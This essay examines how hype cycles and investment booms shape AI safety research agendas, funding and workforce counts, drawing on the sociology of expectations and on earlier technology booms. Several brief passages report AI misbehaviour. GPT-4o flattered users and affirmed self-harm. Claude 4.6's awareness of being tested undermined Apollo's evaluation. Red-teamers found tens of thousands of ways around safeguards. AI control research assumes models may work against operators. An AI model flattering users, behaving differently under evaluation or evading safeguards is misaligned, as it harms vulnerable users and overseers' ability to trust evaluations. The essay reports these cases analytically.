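# How hype cycles affect research agendas and talent in AI safety

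## What AI safety research is and who does it

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A few dozen people did this work in the mid-2010s. By 2025 more than a thousand did, in company laboratories, universities, charities and government institutes. Most of them seem to have arrived after 2022, while investors were putting large sums into AI. Such booms usually bring hype, meaning expectations that surge beyond what the evidence at the time supports. Many observers think hype follows a regular pattern, the hype cycle, in which expectations rise, peak, collapse and partly recover. Safety research is tied to these expectations because companies whose value depends on high hopes for AI provide much of its money, and much of its urgency comes from fears based on the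 same forecasts of rapid progress.

### The work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through deliberate misuse or malfunction. Its glossary defines alignment more narrowly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and it does not address every danger. For example, a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is aligned with its user but unsafe for everyone else. The report also notes that the intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole, so two researchers can share the definition and still disagree about whether a model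 is aligned.

Most practical alignment work happens while a developer is training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements as a reward signal to train the model towards answers people prefer. The weakness is that people sometimes prefer flattery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 specialists, cites the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in April 2025 affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. OpenAI's tests had reportedly missed the problem.

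In red-teaming, testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave, before someone with worse motives finds them. They usually find some. In one competition that Casper and colleagues describe, entrants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products.

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how much damage a model could do if it tried, or if a user asked it to. Evaluators check whether it can help someone make a pathogen, break into computer networks, deceive people or carry out AI research on its own, and developers use the results to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. These tests have become harder to trust. When Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in them, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo said its results were not reliable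 evidence of the model's alignment.

Interpretability researchers try to work out which activity inside a model produces a given output, partly in the hope of detecting deception that the model's behaviour would not reveal. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. One proposal has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and another uses a weaker, better-understood model to review a stronger model's output. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers already increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, even in safety evaluations, and warn that the human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. Researchers in the related field of AI control assume that a model might be working against its operators, and design monitoring and restrictions that would work even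 then.

Agent foundations is the most theoretical of these topics. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study questions such as how an ideal decision-maker should reason about a world it is part of, or when it would accept correction. They need very little equipment, whereas researchers who interpret or red-team the newest commercial systems need computing power and often the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

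### Who pays

AI safety research has four kinds of funder, and the first is AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employs its own interpretability and alignment researchers and pays them partly in shares, so their wealth can rise and fall with the company's value.

Philanthropy pays for much of the work at non-profit organisations and universities. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

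Governments began funding the field later. In 2023, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, inside its science and technology ministry, to test advanced models and do its own research. The newest source of funding is venture capital, which investors put into young companies in exchange for a stake they hope to sell at a large profit. Venture firms have backed Goodfire, which is trying to build a business out of interpretability.

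These sources overlap. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and some donors to safety charities own shares in AI companies.

### How many people

The people who do AI safety research are hard to count, and the results depend heavily on how the field is defined. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a broad definition that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as attacks on training data. It puts the total at about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies accepted conference papers and separates safety from AI ethics. It found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The largest proportional increase came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Ethics papers kept a fairly steady share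 of 5 to 7% throughout.

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety start from the organisations that employ them. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents were working directly to reduce existential risk from AI, up from an earlier estimate of 300. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The fullest attempt since then, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers (in policy, governance and advocacy) in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers in 2025.

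The post lists 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. It estimates each one's headcount from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". If these estimates are right, the technical workforce doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year, while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

Those growth rates are uncertain. The 2025 list is longer than the 2022 list partly because the author found organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. The post's growth curves also assume that every organisation has always had its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The author accepted that the early figures were too high. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for past years, and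 inferred that the current estimate was probably 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025.

The lists leave out some people who work on AI safety, including university researchers whose groups don't use the word "safety" and engineers who spend only part of their time on it. The technical list includes only one Chinese group, a team at Peking University. The lists also overcount. The non-technical list includes 25 people from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work dealt with the risks of very advanced AI.

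The estimates differ most for the AI companies. The post lists 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, 85 in total. About six months later, Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were safety staff, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. Around 200 were at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI.

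Hiring alone can hardly explain a rise from 85 to 373 in half a year, or OpenAI's rise from 15 to 200. The two counts must be measuring different things, and Mentat notes that the column leaves "safety" undefined, so the larger figure may include people who police everyday misuse of a chatbot. The difference affects estimates of how much the field depends on the companies it worries about. On the post's figures, those three companies employ about one in seven technical safety workers. Replacing the 85 with Olson's 373 raises the technical total to nearly 900 and the companies' share to about two in five. The true share is probably between the two, but the higher one deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the post's author inferred company teams mainly from their published research and admitted that this might undercount them.

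There seems to be no published head count of the whole field for the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that he was "pretty confident" the number working on misalignment alone was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, and that his organisation had commissioned newer estimates that were still unpublished. The low thousands is a sensible working figure for the whole field. It also fits the conference data, because 1,282 safety papers in one year is a lot for 600 people.

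### The boom around it

The AI safety field is small compared with the sums going into AI. Casper and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI investment that year was on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest national economies, and that revenues from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400% in a year.

Much of this is a bet on computing power, with no guaranteed return. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres by February 2026. The same experts thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically.

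A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. For a private company, the price comes from the most recent time investors bought shares. If they paid $1 billion for a tenth of the company, its valuation is $10 billion, although nobody has offered to buy the rest at that price. Much of the wealth in a boom consists of such valuations, and employees who hold shares in a private company usually cannot sell them when they like. After a stock market listing, the public can buy the shares, and their price can rise or fall every trading day. Staff and early investors can then sell their shares for cash, usually after a waiting period. They can give that cash away, so the value of a company like Anthropic matters to safety charities as well as to its owners.

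Money on this scale brings pressure for speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported industry insiders' view that the race between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Olson likened spending on safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. Still, a small share of a very large sum can be more than a field has ever had, and the boom has paid for many safety staff, though it also makes them look few by comparison.

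The remaining questions are whether the boom changes which safety problems researchers work on and who does the work, and what happens to the field if the boom ends.

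## How promises and warnings about technology steer research

Research funders have to choose projects before the results exist, so they rely partly on statements about the future, and researchers who want the money learn to make them. Since the 1990s, a group of mostly European sociologists has studied this exchange in a field called the sociology of expectations. They use "expectation" to mean a shared statement about a technology's future, hopeful or fearful, that people act on now. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as present-day descriptions of what a technology will do, so they can have effects today even if they turn out to be wrong.

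Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend studying how people use claims about the future to raise money, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, without judging whether the claims are right. This approach suits a field like AI safety, where people dispute the central forecasts, but a sociologist using it can explain how a warning of catastrophe gained influence without learning whether the catastrophe is likely.

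Kornelia Konrad, who studied the excitement over electronic commerce and interactive television, distinguished collective expectations from private ones. People treat a collective expectation as common knowledge. A laboratory head who doubts it may still have to respond, because funders and rivals will act on it. A professor who thinks human-level AI is a century away may still have to explain in a grant application how the project would help if such AI arrived in ten years.

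### From promise to obligation

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels. Later writers call this process the promise–requirement cycle.

A hype cycle usually starts with a vague idea of a technique that could cure or speed up something people care about. Funders and companies that take the idea seriously put it on their agendas, and to do that they have to specify which parts would have to work, by when, and how anyone would know. *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how the resulting list of functions can then define a protected space, a project and a budget with which researchers can pursue the promise before they have a finished product.

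In return for this protection, researchers have to deliver on the promise that won them the money, and their sponsors judge them against the list. Their results can fall far short of the original promise. According to Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, the results only have to be convincing enough for another round of funding. The researchers then restate the promise, in a stronger or weaker form, and the cycle starts again.

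People who never promised anything can come under the same obligation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and guessed that this would continue for a decade. He later revised the rate to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers came to treat his forecast as a deadline because each assumed that its rivals would meet it.

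Brown and Michael studied a less successful promise, xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. The idea was in disrepute until the early 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting a pig's kidney or heart. One leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator told the researchers that the committee overseeing the field had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone had been thinking about whole organs. The focus on whole organs had shaped the committee's membership, leaving it without an expert on another use of the technique, putting animal cells into the brain. The immune barriers proved harder to overcome than expected, and patients turned their hopes to stem cells.

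The interviews also show why memory is a poor guide to past expectations. One prominent researcher in the field said he had never really understood why people had been so optimistic. Brown and Michael report that all their interviewees looked back coolly on futures they had once been committed to. Hindsight makes an old promise look sillier than it was, so judging whether it was hype requires asking what the evidence supported at the time.

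Confidence in a technology also depends on people's relation to the research. Brown and Michael describe this with the "certainty trough", a concept from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who do the experiments know how messy they are and tend to be cautious. Those who use the results are more confident, and outsiders who oppose the work are doubtful. The same person can sound cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors. Brown and Michael conclude that little restrains exaggeration, because entrepreneurs profit as soon as a promise raises the share price, while investors, patients and policymakers usually bear the consequences if it fails years later.

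Competition for money makes the exaggeration worse. Audétat recounts a study by the sociologist Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. Although an IBM laboratory in Zurich had made an important discovery, Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers speculated far less about future uses than American ones, which wrote of technological dreams and a race with Japan. Physicists in all four countries were working on the same materials, so the difference probably came from press habits and from how the scientists were funded. American universities needed public support for their budgets. Audétat and the science-policy scholar Arie Rip call the wider system a "regime of promising". It is sustained by competitive grants, growing numbers of applicants and media demand for breakthroughs, and could collapse if one of these disappeared.

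The theory is better at describing a cycle than at predicting one. Many of its case studies start from a vision and follow what became of it, which makes successful visions look more powerful than they were. Audétat admits that the cycle does not always fit. Some fields keep their funding for years without delivering what they promised, and others produce results that nobody pays to develop because investors find them dull or they threaten somebody's business.

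### Hype, bubbles, fashions and forecasts

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines hype as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that is supported by neither sound experiments nor rigorous theory. By that definition, a single unsupported claim in a research paper is hype even if nobody repeats it. A narrower definition, a surge of expectations that exceeds the evidence, is more useful here because a claim that nobody acts on cannot redirect a research field.

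Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber, in their history of financial crises, define a speculative bubble as a rise in prices over 15 to 40 months, followed by a collapse. Every bubble needs some hype, but hype can exist without trading, and it can fade slowly or turn out to be justified. A safety topic could therefore lose its hype while AI companies keep their value, or the reverse.

A fashion is a popular practice that people drop when the next one arrives. Management scholars think only a few fashions can dominate at once, because managers can attend to only a few. Hype seems to have no such limit, and hundreds of technologies can attract excited claims in the same year. A forecast is a statement that something will happen with some probability by some date. It can be careful or careless, and people may ignore it. It becomes an expectation when people start to act on it, and it becomes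 hype when they are more confident in it than their reasons justify.

Hyped claims can still turn out to be right. Thais called driverless cars perhaps the most overhyped AI technology and noted that in 2015 Elon Musk of Tesla had described them as almost a solved problem. His claim was hype because the evidence for it was thin at the time. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Musk was mainly wrong about the timing, but that kind of mistake can still waste a great deal of money and many careers.

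### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, who ran alignment research. They set a four-year deadline and said that success was not guaranteed. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

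The announcement contains most of van Lente's cycle. The broad promise was to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI narrowed this to building an automated researcher, about as good as a human one, that could do alignment work at scale, along with methods for training and testing it. The computing pledge and the new team created a protected space for the work. In December 2023 the team published its first big result, on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers on related questions, so the agenda was now shaping work at universities as well.

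In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised 20% and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

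The wording of the pledge allowed this. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and published no schedule. If it later held ten times as much, the pledge would amount to 2% of the total. OpenAI could also have provided most of the promised computing power in the final year and still kept to the wording.

Van Lente's cycle helps explain why the obligation was so lopsided. Usually researchers make the promise and somebody else funds the work, so the funder can demand results or stop the money. Here OpenAI made the promise to the public and also controlled the money. The researchers owed the company a solution within four years, but no outside funder or regulator could make the company provide the chips, so the researchers' remedy was to leave and complain.

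Sociologists of expectations distinguish specific expectations about one project, which are volatile, from general expectations about a field, which last longer. This explains why the expectations for OpenAI's team, with its fifth of the computing power, lasted ten months, while the general expectation that AI systems could do much of the work of aligning their successors survived. Leike took the idea to Anthropic the month the team ended. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September without having a product.

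The hype cycle explains the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team less well. Support is supposed to depend on whether researchers deliver, but this team lost its leaders ten months into a four-year plan, after publishing a well-received paper, and nothing suggests that the company was disappointed with its results. Sutskever, one of the leaders, had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and his position was difficult afterwards. The team was also competing for chips with products that millions of people were using. A simpler account is that OpenAI gave scarce chips to the part of the business that brought in money, and two senior people lost an argument about it. Sociology adds little to this, except perhaps a reason why OpenAI pledged so much in the first place. OpenAI gave up nothing on the day it made the pledge, which helped it attract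 researchers who worried about superintelligence.

### Warnings as expectations

Most of this literature concerns hopes, though Borup and Konrad also count threats and risks as negative expectations. A warning can go through the same cycle as a promise. Someone names a danger, funders ask what would prevent it, and researchers get a protected budget and are expected to deliver results.

A failed warning is harder to recognize than a failed promise. Everybody knows if promised pig kidneys never arrive, but when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, either the warning was wrong or the prevention worked, and for a long time nobody may be able to tell which. Warnings can therefore stay credible longer than promises.

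Critics of AI companies go further and argue that talk of catastrophe adds to the hype. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's account of how powerful its product is, but call that power harmful instead of beneficial. Vinsel's targets included critics of social media who took for granted that the platforms could steer people's behaviour as well as their advertising departments claimed. He also noted that academics had won grants for decades by studying the ethics of one "emerging technology" after another, which gave them a reason to believe in each one. AI safety researchers have a similar incentive, since they would have less to do if AI proved disappointing.

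According to Audétat, gloomy stories do so well because attention is scarce, and by about 2010 the public had heard too many promises about nanotechnology and human enhancement to be excited by another. Stories of disruption were more gripping and more believable. Audétat's main example is a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. One headline soon changed this to a claim that 47% of all jobs would be automated by 2034. More cautious predictions published the following year got almost no attention. Audétat cites a count of about 200 reports on the future of work between 2013 and 2018, two thirds of them from the last two years of that period.

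Audétat names large technology companies as the main source of these predictions, but the examples include two Oxford academics, a bank, a consultancy, a popular historian and a French doctor who was constantly in the media. These gloomy predictions may have suited technology companies, but the companies don't seem to have started them.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies a similar argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a human can. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon check its promises. Deep hype concerns the transformation of civilisation at some unstated date. Its claims are nearly impossible to check now, so it can hold attention and investment for much longer. Uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether humanity will survive, helps sustain it. Belsunces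 Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists who back projects meant to protect humanity, including AI safety projects, can present very risky bets as an ethical duty.

### Does the alarm feed the boom?

The argument depends on four separate claims: that warnings present AI as more powerful than the evidence supports, bring money to AI companies, benefit the people who issue them, and draw attention away from present harms.

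The warnings in 2019 about GPT-2, a text-writing model that is weak by today's standards, went beyond the evidence. That February, OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. In November, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Other warnings are based on actual events. When an update led GPT-4o to endorse some users' self-harm, OpenAI withdrew it within days, which is hard to see as advertising. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool in attacks on about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. This warning is more ambiguous because Anthropic was reporting a crime but also describing how capable its product was. Security researchers complained that the company had published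 too few technical details for others to check.

Incidents like these do not show that AI could kill everyone. That forecast is about systems nobody has built, so no experiment could yet support it, and by Thais's definition it is hype however good the arguments for it are. This definition is too strict for warnings. People who build dams and license medicines have to reason about failures they have not seen, and it is fairer to ask whether their confidence matches their reasons.

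Nobody seems to have shown that warnings about AI's dangers attract investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the GPT-2 announcement, but the order of events is the only evidence that one caused the other. Belsunces Gonçalves studies the statements and documents of AGI's promoters but doesn't compare them with companies that kept quiet about danger. Meta would be a natural comparison. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and Meta still spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Fast-growing sales probably explain the investment better. The claim that AGI's promises cannot be checked has also become less convincing, since developers make many shorter-range predictions about what their models will do, and a good number have come true sooner than sceptics expected.

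People who warn about AI have mixed interests. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had plenty to gain from seeming both powerful and responsible, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, also signed. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely, but at 75 he gave up little by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up more when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back shares from former staff.

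Critics also point to warnings made shortly before a company goes public. American securities law requires a company going public to disclose the serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it omits one. A frightening passage in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of any motive beyond legal caution. A speech by the chief executive in the same month is more suspicious, because no law requires it.

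The alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 cannot by itself settle whether such warnings are justified, since both sides would have predicted it. On the criti-hype view, a dramatic exit from a leading laboratory suggests to the public that its models must be formidable, while on the other view, people were alarmed because the danger is real. If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies to fears as well as hopes, people who hear a worry at second hand will also hold it more firmly than the researchers closest to the work, so the strength of public alarm is a poor measure of the danger.

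Better evidence would be whether a departing researcher points to something others can check, and whether money afterwards moves towards building models or making them safe. Personal sacrifice is limited evidence of sincerity. Staff who leave a private technology company usually lose the shares they have not yet earned but keep the rest, so a former employee can sincerely warn against a company and still gain as its value rises.

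The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms has had the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society such as bias, or about its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them much more whichever headlines they saw.

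Reading a few headlines is a mild treatment, however, and the participants were members of the public, not funders who have to divide a fixed budget between topics. The conference paper counts in *Whose Safety?* are more direct evidence of how topics compete. Ethics kept its share of papers while safety's share grew, although ethics might have gained share if it had not been competing with safety.

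A better-supported version of the argument is that even sincere warnings about a technology can help produce it. Audétat gives the example of *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a war fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and it encouraged him to continue his own work and later to warn that somebody had to develop such a bomb before the Nazis did.

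Two of the largest AI companies were founded by people who took warnings about AI seriously and responded by raising money to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly on the argument that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, so a company concerned about safety has to build them.

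## The hype cycle model and the record of AI's earlier booms

The best-known model of how expectations rise and fall is the hype cycle, from Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy. Jackie Fenn, an analyst in her first year there, drew the curve in 1995 for a report to clients. Word Spy's dictionary entry on the term credits Howard Fosdick with an earlier, closely related phrase, "hype curve".

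Fenn plotted expectations against time. The curve starts with an innovation trigger, when a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. Expectations climb to a peak of inflated expectations, where, according to Gartner, there is still more hype than proof. They then drop into a trough of disillusionment as the excitement fades and early users report poor performance and low returns. On the slope of enlightenment, people learn what the technology is good for, and on the plateau of productivity, it comes into ordinary use. Gartner says the whole cycle typically takes three to five years. Fenn named the stages with John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* in mind, and, as in the book, the low point is followed by a happy ending.

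Gartner's analysts place each technology as a dot on the curve and publish new charts every year, with more than 130 on offer in 2025. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter in a book on the business of hype, reports Fenn's account that the chart was at first an "adopter beware" message. Later the firm's clients used it to time their moves, and some treated the trough as a good moment to buy cheaply. The curve has thus become an expectation that people act on. If enough investors believe that a peak always comes before a trough, some will sell at what they take to be the peak.

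### Do technologies follow the curve?

The curve is hard to test because its vertical axis has no units. Some versions label it "visibility" without explaining how to measure that. Researchers usually count newspaper articles instead, which is reasonable but measures journalists' interest rather than investors' confidence or engineers' opinions. The trough also has no set length, so supporters of a technology that has missed its targets can say it is merely late, and can still say it is in the trough after ten years without a recovery.

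Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They recommended keeping the idea that some technologies go through peaks, disappointments and recoveries, and adding it to older models of how technologies spread, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed every emerging-technology chart that Gartner published from 2000 to 2016. In a passage quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He argued that people think it does because they look at the technologies around them and remember a journey from excitement through disappointment to success. In a similar review in 2024, *The Economist* estimated that only about a fifth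 of technologies go through the full cycle to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

One weakness of these checks is that Gartner's analysts decide where each dot goes, so the charts partly reflect their judgment. A technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, acquired a new name or stopped interesting Gartner. But this weakness should favour the model, since the analysts believe in the curve, and most of the dots still don't follow it.

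Case studies avoid the problem by following a few technologies closely. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) covers internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, chosen because they differed in the kind of technology and in who would use it. The shape of the hype varied greatly between them. The paper also concludes that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. A field can survive a failed trial more easily if people still believe in it, and it is easier to defend after losing its reputation if people still want the problem solved.

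The kind of technology seems to matter too. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars, which use ordinary petrol stations, with fuel-cell cars, which need a new network of hydrogen stations. Companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when they need others to build new infrastructure for a technology. AI developers who need vast data centres and power supplies have the same incentive.

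### Fuel cells after the peak

In 2010, Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard asked what happens to research after a hype ends. They studied stationary fuel cells, which generate electricity and heat for buildings, and counted German press articles about them from 1993 onward, using combinations of search words to separate them from fuel cells for cars. Coverage peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cells. For comparison, it ran 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Coverage then fell and the forecasts shrank.

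Research and development went on largely as before. Organisers kept up their regular conference series, which Ruef and Markard treated as a sign of lasting interest because a series depends on people coming back. The number of one-off conferences followed press coverage more closely, peaking in 2002, a year after the coverage did. Some projects did fail, including a one-megawatt plant that Siemens and several electricity companies gave up in 2002 because no gas turbine small enough was available. But from 2003 the European Union increased its commitment, with a growth plan that earmarked €2.8 billion for hydrogen and fuel cells between 2005 and 2015.

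Ruef and Markard gave two reasons for this. People had lowered their expectations of fuel cells, but they still believed that the world would need cleaner and less centralised energy, which was what had made fuel cells attractive. Companies and governments had also turned promises into programmes, networks and budgets during the hype, a clear example of the promise–requirement cycle, and these remained after the articles disappeared.

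Ruef and Markard did not directly measure whether people in the industry shared the expectations they read in the press, or how far those expectations changed anyone's work. A small sample of trade magazines suggested that professionals were saying much the same things as the newspapers. The study also covers only the first few years after the peak, and a loss of confidence may not show in a ten-year public programme until the programme is due for renewal.

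Other researchers found more damage in the wider hydrogen field. In *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, Bakker and Budde described a community that was struggling to raise research money after ten years of hype, especially from private sources, and felt that its own earlier promises were to blame. Their *Technological hype and disappointment* found that disappointment did most harm where high hopes had not yet led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, also found that different kinds of organisation reacted differently to the same disappointment.

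The two pictures are more compatible than they first seem, because public programmes with budgets fixed for years carried on, while private investors were free to leave and often did. A field's funding contracts are therefore a better guide than its press coverage to what will happen to it after a peak.

### The disputed winter of the 1970s

AI has a longer record of booms than most technologies. In the usual story it has had two "winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, when disappointed sponsors withdrew their money.

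The founders of the field raised sponsors' expectations too high. Herbert Simon, one of the best known of them, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. The usual account of what followed centres on a report that James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of research that used computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding work meant to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. In this account, British support then collapsed and sponsors in other countries began to ask harder questions.

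Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes most of this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists. He writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, run by Donald Michie in Edinburgh. It is unclear whether an attack on that laboratory caused an international collapse, or how it could have.

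American funding did tighten, but Haigh points to a different cause. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. The agency was renamed DARPA, the D standing for defence. Until then it had given large sums to a few well-connected groups, chiefly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without requiring them to compete formally or commit to particular results. The change would have hurt those groups even if their research had been going well.

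Haigh then looked for signs that the field as a whole had shrunk. SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was taking a larger share of computer scientists' attention, and one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

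He argues that these numbers differ from the usual story because the people who wrote the memoirs were the ones who had lost money. The big contracts had only ever gone to a few institutions, whose researchers and former students gave the keynote speeches and shaped how the field remembers its past. Researchers at less famous universities did not lose large ARPA contracts because they had never had them.

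Haigh calls this analysis a first step, and it does not prove that nothing went wrong. Joining a special interest group costs little, so the figures measure interest in AI better than paid research posts. A field can gain thousands of members while its best-equipped laboratories dismiss staff. The analysis is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the 1970s as a precedent, because the top of the field lost money while the number of people interested in AI grew rapidly.

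### The boom in expert systems

Haigh does accept that there was a winter at the end of the 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes a boom built on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying a few hundred or a few thousand rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert such as a doctor or geologist, wrote down the rules the expert seemed to follow, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert whenever the program made a mistake.

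The pitch to companies for expert systems was that human experts are scarce and expensive. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into plans for assembling them. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system were saving it more than $40 million a year.

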